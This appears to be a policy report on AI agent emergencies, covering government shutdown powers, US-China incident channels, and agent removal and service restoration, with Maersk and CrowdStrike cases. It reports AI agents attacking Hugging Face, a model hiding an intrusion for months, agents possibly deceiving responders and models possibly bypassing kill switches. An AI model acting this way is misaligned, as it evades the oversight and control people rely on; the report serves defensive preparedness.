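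The Federal Power Act has a more recent provision for "grid security emergencies", including malicious electronic attacks. Once the president declares one, the Secretary of Energy can issue emergency orders to electricity companies. Each order lasts at most 15 days unless the Secretary renews it. But the orders must protect or restore the reliability of the grid, whereas a Class 2 measure on Gruetzemacher's scale could require deliberately cutting power to people so that agents stop running. The Secretary could argue that a short blackout would prevent a longer one, but that argument would be much weaker if the agents were attacking banks rather than the grid itself.

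### China

China has put AI into its general emergency system instead of creating a separate shutdown power. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" among the areas that need monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI disasters on the scale of natural ones. Their reading seems reasonable, especially since President Xi Jinping called for AI emergency response systems two months later. But including AI security in the list does not establish when an official should stop a model.

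Guidelines from TC260, a national standards committee, are more specific. The final version, from September 2025, divides incidents involving generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity. It follows the four phases of China's emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Companies should automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs, respond quickly to incidents, and assess their response afterwards. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, though Zhang and colleagues observe that China's rules still deal mainly with content and ordinary security problems.

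Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators require developers to commit in advance to a frontier safety policy. The developer would announce how it tests for dangerous abilities, which results would cross a threshold, and what safeguards would follow. This would strengthen prevention and monitoring, the first two phases. They compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. It could still help in an emergency, because an official who already has a model's test results can judge more quickly how much danger the model poses.

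A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, is similar. Its "yellow lines" call for more protection and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on developing or releasing the model.

Chinese officials could probably find a legal basis for a shutdown order more easily than American ones. Emergency law gives governments broad powers, and the Cybersecurity Law allows them to limit network communications in a particular area during a major security incident, with the State Council's approval. Providers of public AI services that can influence opinion must also register, so regulators know whom to contact. These rules let officials act quickly. The emergency law requires proportionate measures, but a company would have little chance of getting an independent court to overturn a decision by top leaders, even if it was mistaken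 or politically motivated.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model where this is "necessary and appropriate". If the developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

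The procedure suits an investigation better than an emergency. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger, and the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model before acting. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before a decision, but officials can shorten or skip this step in urgent cases. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but it stays in force unless a court suspends it.

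The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act asks developers to plan for loss of control and three other extreme risks. Zhang and colleagues explain that companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the law, while those that don't sign it must show this another way. A developer should therefore already have relevant plans when the Commission contacts it, but it will have written them itself and for its own models.

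Withdrawing a model ends its supply in the EU, but it also might not stop agents, because copies running elsewhere might still reach European systems. National authorities can order particular AI systems that threaten health, safety or basic rights to be withdrawn or recalled, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. Neither procedure lets the EU disconnect a data centre or cut off electricity. Member states, which keep primary responsibility for national security, would have to use their own emergency laws to do that.

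Britain would rely on a general law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It defines an emergency partly by its effects, including loss of life and disruption of money, energy, communications or health services. Agents that shut down hospital systems across a region would meet this definition, but the attack on Hugging Face would not. In an emergency, ministers can make regulations if existing laws are not enough. They could take over property or order a British data centre to close. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and courts can review whether they are necessary and compatible with human rights.

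These limits are stricter than those in the American bill. Ministers never used the power in the Act's first 20 years, which included the COVID-19 pandemic, so nobody knows how quickly officials could draft suitable regulations for an AI incident. A British order would also have little direct force over an American developer whose models run abroad. The UK AI Security Institute has the expertise to advise ministers, but the government set it up without the power to give developers orders.

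In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that the UK government had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. Without one, several departments could each see a minor fault and none recognise an emergency, and broad emergency powers would then be of little use.

### What an order could add

Developers can usually stop their own models and often have good reason to. OpenAI stopped the research model without a government order once it knew what its agents had done. Before July 20, an order could not have helped with the attack on Hugging Face because no official knew which company to send it to. Better detection would have helped more in that case than a new shutdown power.

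An order would matter more when a company delays because outsiders are suffering most of the harm. It could also make several companies act together, so that agents could not continue running at the one that waited longest. A lawful order would give some protection to a company that may break its contracts by cutting off customers. Supporters of the Kill Switch Act also stress the duty to build the means of carrying out a shutdown. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill as a step towards ensuring that people have "a foot ready at the brake". This duty might be useful even if the Secretary never issued an order, because in July OpenAI had no tool for finding and halting every evaluation of one type.

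### Political misuse and mistaken orders

The June order came after months of conflict between Anthropic and the administration. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms barring their use in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order and connected it with that earlier decision. Just Security, a law and policy journal, found no clear reason why Anthropic's models had been singled out.

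None of this proves that the motive was political. Amazon's researchers had reported something. The government also lifted the controls within three weeks, which would be odd if it mainly wanted to punish the company. But suspicion is hard to dispel when the order is secret and the standard is unpublished. Other companies may conclude that staying on good terms with the president protects them better than improving their safeguards.

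Officials could also make a mistake in good faith. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws, withdrawing its two models did little to protect anyone. In an agent incident, the authorities might shut down the wrong system. Hugging Face knew that it was fighting an AI agent days before it knew whose agent it was, and an agent can give a false name. A hostile state could make its own attack look like the work of an American model, in the hope that the US government would switch that model off.

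A shutdown order affects every service that depends on the model, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises for businesses. Anthropic's customers could still use its older models in June, so many had a fallback. They would have had far fewer alternatives if the order had covered everything the company ran, which might happen when investigators don't know which version is at fault.

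An order may also miss the most dangerous copies. The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that earn large sums from offering a model as a service, so the publisher of a free open-weight model would often be exempt. The department could perhaps reach a large cloud company that hosts the model for customers, but not a copy on private hardware. American officials could investigate abroad only where the law allows, and a foreign developer with no American business could ignore a fine. During an attack by such a model, shutting down American systems could deprive defenders of useful tools while the attackers' model kept running. DW also reports concerns that future models may learn to bypass a kill switch, which would leave even a willing developer unable to comply.

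These are serious objections to a broad, permanent power, but they are less convincing as reasons to have no law at all, because the government acted in June without one. An expert quoted by Gizmodo argued that export law is not "a roving license to ban unsafe products" and that the administration should ask Congress for a law on dangerous models. Anthropic, which had just lost access to its own products, also supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. If Congress does not create a limited power, a future president facing a frightening incident would probably improvise one from whatever law was available.

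### Limits on a shutdown power

Orders that expire would reduce the damage from both abuse and error. A legislature could let officials stop a model for 48 hours on reasonable suspicion, since evidence is scarce at the start of an incident and a short stop is easier to reverse. To extend the order, officials would have to show stronger evidence to a judge or an independent technical panel. The American grid law and the British emergency law already have time limits that legislators could copy in the Kill Switch Act.

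Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed requiring a third-party assessment before the government blocks a model, as well as protection against favouritism. Officials could guard against favouritism by testing comparable models from other companies in the same way. If three models can do the same harm, officials should have to restrict all three or explain why only one is dangerous. A full assessment takes too long for the first hours of an attack, so it would work better as a condition for renewing an order than for issuing one.

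The order should also allow the people trying to contain the incident to keep working. The authorities could exempt the developer's repair staff, approved security teams and trusted partners in other countries from the start, instead of restoring their access two weeks later, as happened in June. The Kill Switch Act would require the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and an order could then require a backup or an earlier version instead of a complete stop. Applying the same duty to each emergency order would be safer, because the services at risk will differ between incidents.

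Some details would still have to stay secret, since publishing a jailbreak or an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Officials could still announce at once that an order exists, which model it covers and which legal test they think it has met. They could give the technical evidence to the court and a congressional committee right away, and publish it once the flaw no longer put anyone at risk. The Kill Switch Act already requires a report to Congress on every order, but it sets no deadline, so the report might arrive long after the model was back online.

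## Coordination between governments

A shutdown order has little force outside the country that issues it, and agents can easily work across borders. Suppose agents built on an American company's model are running in data centres in Ireland and Singapore and corrupting payment records in Brazil. No single government has both the information and the authority to end the incident. Brazilian officials can see the damage caused by the agents but cannot shut them down. Irish and Singaporean officials could have the machines switched off but have not been told which ones. The US government could order the developer to stop the model, but it might first hear of the problem from Brazil.

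### Emergency measures that look like attacks

Brazil might be tempted to break into the foreign data centres on its own and delete the agents. Irish engineers would then see a foreign government's hackers destroying files in the middle of an unexplained crisis. Measures at home can cause alarm too, because a government that abruptly cut its international network links and put its military hackers on alert would be doing much of what it might do before starting a war. The nuclear pulses that Vermeer examined are the extreme case, because they would work only if other nuclear powers chose not to retaliate.

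Advance notice helps only if it reaches the people watching for an attack. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. Officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they realised the rocket was no threat.

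A direct line between leaders can prevent one government from misreading another's actions. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a text link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the war of June 1967, Washington used the link to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the area.

Experts in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* warn that autonomous AI could leave US and Chinese leaders very little time to prevent a nuclear crisis. Their proposals include putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over serious cyberattacks, and opening a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. The hotline is probably the easiest to agree on because neither country would have to give up a weapon.

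### What to settle on the first day

During an AI incident, governments need contacts in other countries who will answer their calls. More than 100 countries have named officials in a United Nations directory of contacts for cyber incidents, which opened in 2024. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, also requires its members to have a contact available at all hours. Governments could use either network to send the first message about an AI incident, although a police officer who handles online fraud may not know whom to contact at an AI company. A government can also refuse to talk, as China's defence minister did when he declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

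The governments then need a shared description of what is happening. It should give times, affected systems, network addresses, the measures already tried, and how certain officials are of each point. Officials should keep any suspicions about who is to blame separate, so that a dispute over blame does not delay the rest.

A common severity scale would make descriptions of an incident easier to understand. Nuclear regulators have had a scale from 0 to 7 since 1990, but early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident 4 and raised it to 7 a month later. For AI, Gruetzemacher's three classes are only a proposal, and they depend on which response an incident justifies. Two governments could agree about the damage but disagree about the class if one were more reluctant to switch off its networks.

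Each government also needs a way to check what the other tells it. It is hard to prove that nobody ordered an attack, but a government can easily compare a list of times and network addresses with its own logs. OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered in much this way that they were investigating the same incident. The victim's government can also check whether a shutdown happened. If the developer stops the model at an agreed minute, the agents' activity in the victim's country should stop soon afterwards. If it continues, another copy may be running, or the developer may not have stopped the model as promised.

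A government that asks another for a shutdown should identify the accounts or model involved, specify how long the shutdown should last and ask the other government to preserve the evidence. The other government will want to know what the shutdown would disrupt at home. It may prefer a milder measure, such as suspending particular customers, and it may have no legal power to do more.

Governments also have to trust each other not to take advantage of the crisis. A warning about a weakness in a model or a power grid could help a hostile state attack it. Governments could promise to use what they learn only for the response, and not to attack systems that the incident has damaged. Nobody can fully verify such a promise, so a country would be wise to share only what responders need.

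### The nuclear conventions of 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, and the government acknowledged the accident only after Sweden asked questions. It did not give other countries a full account until late August.

Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two treaties on September 26, 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The agency already employed nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member. Its staff had also published voluntary guidelines on sharing information and assistance in 1984 and 1985. These had attracted little interest before the accident, but they gave the negotiators something to work from.

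The Convention on Early Notification applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The country where the accident happens must immediately notify any countries that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then provide further details as they become available, such as the probable cause, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. Every member must name a contact who is continuously available.

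The Convention on Assistance lets a country ask for experts, equipment or medical treatment. A country that is asked must quickly say whether it can help, but it does not have to help. The requesting country normally stays in charge of the work on its own territory.

These conventions have a mixed record. Assistance has worked well for small emergencies. In 2001, three men in Georgia found abandoned radioactive devices in a forest and used them to keep warm. The IAEA helped organise the recovery of the devices, and hospitals in France and Russia treated the most badly injured. Notification has been less reliable. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied any accident at its nuclear complex there, and no country has accepted responsibility. The amounts that reached other countries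 were too small to be dangerous, so it is unclear whether anyone had a duty to report it.

Governments also moved fast in 1986 because they left out the hardest questions. Neither nuclear convention sets safety standards for reactors or penalties for failing to report an accident, and governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994. An AI convention that covered only warnings and help might pass as quickly, but a country harmed by AI agents may have no independent way to tell where they came from. This is usually less of a problem with nuclear accidents, and Sweden could detect the fallout in 1986 without Soviet cooperation.

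### The health regulations and the reason to stay silent

The **International Health Regulations** bind 196 countries to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). An older version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty under it to report SARS, a new disease, when cases appeared in late 2002. The current version, which took effect in 2007, does not depend on a list of that kind. Officials have 48 hours to assess an unusual event by asking four questions:

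- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

The International Health Regulations require countries to ask whether a health event has a serious public health impact, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. A similar test would suit AI agents better than a list of forbidden acts, because nobody can predict everything they might do.

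The WHO may also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them, which the government must start to do within 24 hours. In the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the WHO's office in China learned of the first cluster on December 31, 2019, from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health authority. It asked for confirmation the next day and received an answer on January 3. Security companies and cloud providers could provide such early reports of AI incidents, if some international body had the right to follow them up.

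The International Health Regulations have not removed the main reason governments delay reporting outbreaks, which is fear of how other countries will respond. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and their government promptly reported it. Within days, many countries had banned flights from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. A government whose companies sell AI models could likewise fear that other countries would ban its models or disconnect its data centres as soon as it admitted a problem.

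A simple calculation shows how much the reaction matters. (The numbers are invented.) Suppose that reporting an incident brings restrictions worth $1 billion in lost trade and help worth $100 million, a net loss of $900 million. A government that stays silent loses nothing unless others find out. If they do, it faces the same restrictions and a further $500 million in penalties and lost trust, without the help. Reporting is the cheaper choice only if the chance of discovery is above

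$900 million ÷ $1.5 billion = 60%

If other countries agreed to limit their restrictions to $400 million, the threshold would fall to

$300 million ÷ $900 million ≈ 33%

A hidden incident does damage as it grows, which gives governments a further reason to report it. But a government that expects the incident to end by itself may ignore that damage, so a promise of restraint from its trading partners could encourage reporting more than a stricter deadline would.

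### Agreements and teams prepared in advance

Chatham House, a British research institute, recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements before an AI crisis so that governments don't have to negotiate from scratch during one. The main obligations, wording and methods of enforcement would already be drafted. Each agreement should have separate parts, so that governments can choose the ones that fit the crisis, and should use existing institutions where possible. Officials could agree on a text now and leave formal approval until later.

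Chatham House's main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which cut the use of certain refrigerant gases. A complete draft existed years before governments were ready to adopt it, which shows that drafting can come before political support. But governments were not acting under the time pressure of an emergency, so Chernobyl is better evidence that preparation saves time in a crisis. Chatham House would also postpone questions about enforcement, sharing costs and limits on sovereignty, which are the ones most likely to divide governments when a crisis comes.

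Chatham House also wants governments to use existing contacts between technical experts, who can often keep talking when diplomats cannot, and to set up back-channels between decision-makers. It considers large international forums too slow for an emergency but useful beforehand for agreeing on terms and "red lines", events that would automatically trigger an agreed procedure.

The national AI security institutes could provide the technical staff. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, launched a network of these institutes in 2024, and they have since tested AI agents together. Chatham House proposes that the network host teams to help other countries diagnose and contain incidents, as the WHO does with doctors during outbreaks. The teams would first serve allies that already share intelligence. Starting with allies is realistic, but China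 was not among the network's founding members, so the teams would be least useful in an incident between countries that deeply mistrust each other.

Several countries could also investigate an incident together and publish a joint finding. Britain and the EU did something similar in December 2024, when they jointly blamed Russia for a cyber threat. A joint finding from allies is harder to dismiss than one country's accusation, but a rival may still reject it. An investigation that included a neutral country would probably persuade more people.

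### The US and Chinese alert channel

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but by early December 2026 neither had announced that the channel was working. Ruhl (2024) proposed one before the agreement, in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, just after officials from the two countries had met in Geneva to discuss AI. Those talks produced no results. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wrote in May that earlier dialogues had failed but that conditions were much better than in 2024.

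US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on September 20. Export controls on chips were not part of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The two countries held their first AI dialogue under this arrangement that month, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments announced the channel a few days later, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the American one uses "SI" for super intelligence. The quoted sentences do not define an incident or name the offices that would respond.

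On November 10, Bessent said he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems and expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the alert channel was still in development and would cover serious incidents involving each country's models.

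That wording could leave a gap, because officials who didn't know whose agents were behind an attack would need to be able to call the other government and ask whether the agents were theirs before either side knew whether the incident qualified. In July, for example, nobody knew for several days whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, as Xiong (2026) reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

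*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel limited to technical information. Officials would use it routinely so that it is ready in an emergency. It would cover risks that both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by third parties. The governments would handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels. Keeping accusations out should make both sides more willing to use the channel. But in the first hours officials may be unable to tell an accident from an attack, so the channel should accept any incident until there is good evidence that a state ordered it.

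*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes that the United States and China hold joint reviews after incidents and adapt existing military links, including the telephone line between their defence ministries. Military contacts matter because soldiers might mistake an emergency measure for an attack. In September the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

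In October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a secure US-China hotline modelled on the one between Washington and Moscow. It would be used for incidents that threaten either country's security, and was part of a plan that also included compulsory safety standards (IANS, *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*, 2026). Congress could use such a law to give the hotline permanent staff, so that it would not depend on good relations between the two presidents.

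| Arrangement | Who proposed it or set it up | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US-China channel for AI incidents | Ruhl in 2024; Bessent in September 2026 | Agreed, with no announcement that it is working |
| US-China dialogue on AI | The two governments | First round held in September 2026 |
| AI agreements drafted in advance | Chatham House | Proposal |
| Cross-border technical response teams | Chatham House | Proposal; the institutes that would host them already work together |
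| Shared severity scale for AI incidents | Gruetzemacher, among others | Proposal |
| Directory of contacts for cyber incidents | United Nations members | In use since 2024 |

### Mistrust, secrecy and rivalry

A government attacked by AI agents from a rival country has good reason to suspect the rival of doing it deliberately, since states do carry out cyberattacks and could falsely claim that one was an AI accident. Accepting that claim too easily would encourage attackers to use it, but never accepting it could turn a real accident into a conflict. The rival government can make the claim more believable by stopping the agents at once, handing over evidence and paying for the damage, which an attacker would be reluctant to do.

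That evidence may be hard to share, because a full transcript could reveal how a model works or how to misuse it. OpenAI let METR's researchers study its agents in its own offices, but it is unlikely to invite Chinese officials to do the same. Outside experts accepted by both countries could instead examine the records and report only whether the records supported the government's account. The countries would have to choose these experts before an incident, since neither would trust people the other had picked during one.

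Commercial rivalry has continued alongside the talks. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also points to accusations of AI theft. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump opposes global rules he thinks would hold AI back.

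An alert channel is still possible, because it would not limit what either country builds. In an article summarised by PYMNTS, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander of the Brookings Institution want the countries to exchange technical information and build trust instead of treating the talks as arms control. The Cold War agreements of 1963 and 1986 support their position, because the two sides were at least as hostile then as the United States and China are now.

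Even if Washington and Beijing set up a hotline, they might not use it. According to AI CERTs, Ruhl insists that a hotline works only if China answers consistently. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) stresses regular contact, and that seems the best remedy available. Officials who exchange reports of minor incidents every month will at least know whom to call and what a normal message looks like. Washington would also need to decide what to say, and players in a RAND exercise proposed conflicting options for dealing with China.

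### What smaller states can do

Most countries have no company that develops the most capable models, and many have few specialists who could investigate an incident. When a ransomware gang disrupted much of Costa Rica's government in 2022, the country declared a national emergency and relied partly on help from the United States, Spain and private companies. If agents harmed dozens of countries at once, those helpers would be busy at home. Smaller states could agree in advance to share specialists within a region. The IAEA keeps a register of the experts and equipment that its members are willing to lend in a nuclear emergency.

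A state without AI developers may still have data centres, submarine cables or large buyers of AI services. Ireland and Singapore could require data centres on their territory to keep an emergency contact and to act on lawful requests from abroad. Any government that buys AI services can demand the developer's emergency number, prompt warning of incidents and the ability to cut off the agents itself. A small country would have more bargaining power if it negotiated these terms together with its neighbours.

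Smaller states can also supply evidence and ideas. Sweden exposed the Chernobyl accident with ordinary monitoring equipment at a power station. Estonia suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, and the next year it began hosting a NATO-accredited centre where lawyers and engineers study how to respond to such attacks. In 2009, Micronesia, a Pacific country of roughly 100,000 people, was among the first to propose the cuts in refrigerant gases that became the Kigali Amendment. The United States later championed those cuts. A small state could likewise draft an agreement on AI incidents before the larger powers are ready to sign one.

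## Removing the agents, restoring services and informing the public

Containment keeps networks, accounts or machines out of use, so people want to reconnect them almost at once. Gruetzemacher warns that responders who do this while the threat remains are roughly back where they started. They could be worse off, because the agents may have learned how people respond. OpenAI made a small version of this mistake in July 2026, when it resumed its tests too soon.

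### Removing agents and their access

To remove the agents, responders first need a list of everything the agents used or changed. After an ordinary break-in, the list consists mainly of machines and accounts, but AI agents may also have copied model files, opened cloud accounts, scheduled programs to start later and left notes for one another. Responders should build the list from logs that the agents could not alter and compare it with suppliers' records. For example, a cloud company's invoice may include a server that nobody on staff remembers ordering.

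Administrators should next replace credentials, working from clean machines because an agent on their own computer could read each new password as they typed it. They need to change nearly all credentials at once, since one old key may open the store that holds the new ones. On Windows networks, they have to change the password of a special account twice, because the network accepts login tickets based on either the current or the previous password.

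Responders then wipe the affected machines and rebuild them from backups made before the agents arrived. The date they arrived can be hard to establish. Anthropic took seven months to discover its model's January break-in, so a victim that restored its systems from a March backup could have brought back anything the model had left behind. An older backup is safer but loses more work. A sensible compromise is to reinstall the software from its makers and restore only the data from backup.

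That data needs closer checking than it would after most cyberattacks, because a newly installed AI agent might read a stray note in a shared folder and act on it, while a payroll program would be unaffected. Responders should therefore copy agents' saved memories and shared workspaces for investigators, then empty them.

Rebuilt systems should start in a "safe mode" until responders have verified that the threat is gone, as Gruetzemacher recommends. He suggests that AI data centres may need their own version. He does not specify what it would allow, but it could let a few approved programs run without outgoing connections or the ability to start new machines, which would limit what a surviving agent could do. After a power shutdown, responders could disconnect networks before turning the electricity back on, so that any remaining copies would restart in isolation.

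Agents still running inside a contained network may try to deceive or persuade the people removing them, so staff deciding whether to reconnect it should not rely on reports written by the affected systems.

### How much certainty is enough

Suppose that 1,000 copies of an agent are hidden on a network and that each search finds 90% of those remaining. (These numbers are invented.) After *k* searches the expected number left is

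1,000 × 0.1^*k*

which is 10 after two searches and 0.01 after five. Five searches would leave only about a 1% chance that any copy survived. But this assumes that every copy is equally easy to find each time. If 20 copies are on devices that the search tool cannot inspect, such as old routers or employees' home computers, a hundred searches will leave all 20 in place. Responders learn more by changing the method, for instance by watching network traffic or looking for unexplained use of chips, than by repeating the same search.

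To be almost sure that the agents could do no more harm, a country would have to replace its network and computing equipment or leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely. Gruetzemacher doubts that any country would do either unless the incident had come close to threatening humanity's survival. He thinks recovery can begin while the agents are contained but not yet removed, although recovery will then be harder and less likely to succeed fully.

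Most responders will have to accept some risk that an agent survives when they restore services, and how much depends largely on how fast they could contain the agents again. A retailer that can disconnect its warehouse software within minutes might reasonably restart with a 5% chance of a surviving agent. An electricity company should want a much lower chance, because containing the agents again could mean a second blackout.

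### Which services return first

Officials could rank services for restoration by how long people can go without them. A patient on a ventilator can survive only minutes without power, a household can manage a few days on stored water, and people can go longer without card payments if shops accept cash. Most services also need others to restart, so the ranking would have to account for those dependencies too.

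| Service | What it needs to restart | How people can manage meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| **Power** | Fuel, staff, and contact between control rooms and power stations | Generators and batteries at essential sites |
| **Communications** | Power at phone masts and exchanges | Radio and messengers |
| **Water** | Power for pumps, and treatment chemicals | Stored water and tankers |
| **Health care** | Power, water, communications and medicines | Paper records; postponing routine operations |
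| **Payments** | Power, communications and intact bank records | Cash and written credit |
| **Food** | Refrigeration, fuel, transport and payments | Household stocks and public distribution |

Some of these dependencies are circular. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, grid operators cut electricity to save the system and in doing so shut off some of the gas facilities that supplied the power stations. The owners had not registered those facilities as essential. Communications networks can create the same problem. When a configuration error took down the Canadian network Rogers in July 2022, more than 12 million customers lost service, many people could not call emergency services, and the country's main debit card system failed. Rogers' own engineers also depended on the network, and they took about 14 hours to find the cause.

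Power and basic communications therefore have to be restored at the same time, which is awkward if responders want to keep the Internet off. Electricity companies can avoid this problem if they have their own radio or telephone links, separate from the public network. Water and hospitals should generally be restored next. Payments and food distribution can follow in stages, starting with whatever lets people buy groceries and fuel.

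An agent incident also raises the question of whether a service can run without AI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) recommends that infrastructure operators keep older or manual ways of working, although these are less efficient and cost money to maintain. He expects that after a power cut caused by AI, crews may spend more time removing "information debris" from the company's management systems than clearing fallen trees.

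A good recovery depends on more than speed. Gruetzemacher argues that it should leave people free to change course later and avoid concentrating power. A government could probably restore services sooner by handing the whole job to the one AI company whose systems still worked, but it might then depend on that company for years.

### Maersk after NotPetya

On June 27, 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian tax software into the network of Maersk, a Danish company that shipped about one in seven of the world's containers. The malware seems to have been meant purely to destroy, though it looked like a ransom demand. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017) reports that affected port terminals could not move cargo for up to two days. Maersk's terminal in Los Angeles stayed shut until July 1.

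The company first restored the work that moved cargo. By Friday, June 30, it was taking online bookings again and had resumed deliveries at its major ports, according to Fortune (2017). It reopened its key applications the following Monday, and business was back to normal after about two weeks.

Maersk's staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, according to its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe (SecurityWeek). He said that such work would normally take at least six months, and that the volume of business fell by only 20% while Maersk had almost no computers (CIO Dive). Employees kept goods moving by using WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes.

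Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* puts the damage to profits at $250 million to $300 million, a little under 1% of that year's revenue. In the report, Snabe complains that the shipping industry's processes are still largely manual and paper-based, and says he wants to digitise them. Those processes probably helped Maersk's staff improvise so well without computers. A company that had replaced its booking clerks with AI agents would have had fewer people who knew how to take bookings by hand.

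The recovery also depended on luck. NotPetya destroyed the main and backup copies of Maersk's Active Directory, the Microsoft software that records which people and machines may use a network, a possibility the company had never considered, according to Dark Reading. Staff then learned that a power cut in Lagos had kept one copy offline during the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* reports that many data backups also survived, but their index was on an infected server. Companies should therefore protect their backup index and directory as carefully as their data. Andy Powell, who later ran Maersk's security, concluded that only offline backups are safe and that companies must check that they work (Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*).

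Recovering from an agent incident could be harder in at least two ways. NotPetya struck quickly, so a copy of Maersk's directory that had been offline that day was clean. Agents that had been inside a network for weeks might already have added their own accounts to the directory, and restoring a copy with those accounts would let them back in. Maersk's staff could also trust the WhatsApp groups they had set up within minutes. An agent with a stolen phone number could join such a group and give instructions under a manager's name.

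### The CrowdStrike outage

A faulty CrowdStrike update, not an attack, caused the outage of July 19, 2024. CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, but most of the 8.5 million Windows computers that had crashed by then could not restart normally.

The repair was simple, but somebody often had to be at the machine to start it in a restricted mode and delete a file. Encrypted disks also needed a recovery key, and some companies had stored their keys on computers that had crashed too. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million of them would take more than 2 million hours, or about 1,000 working years. CrowdStrike reported that over 97% of its Windows software was running again by July 25. Jackson cites an estimate of about $13 billion for the worldwide cost.

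Services did not always resume as soon as the computers were working again. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and took much longer to recover than most of its rivals, partly because its crew-assignment software could not catch up with the backlog. Hospitals or freight companies that restored their agents after a shutdown would also have several days of unrecorded work to catch up on.

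Backups mattered much less in the CrowdStrike outage than at Maersk, because companies had lost little data. The number of people available to visit the machines mattered more, as did the number of organisations using the same product. Airlines, banks and hospitals that had no dealings with one another failed within the same hour. Each customer could have bought security software from two suppliers, but that is expensive. CrowdStrike later adopted a cheaper remedy by releasing this kind of update in stages, so that a fault would appear on a few machines first.

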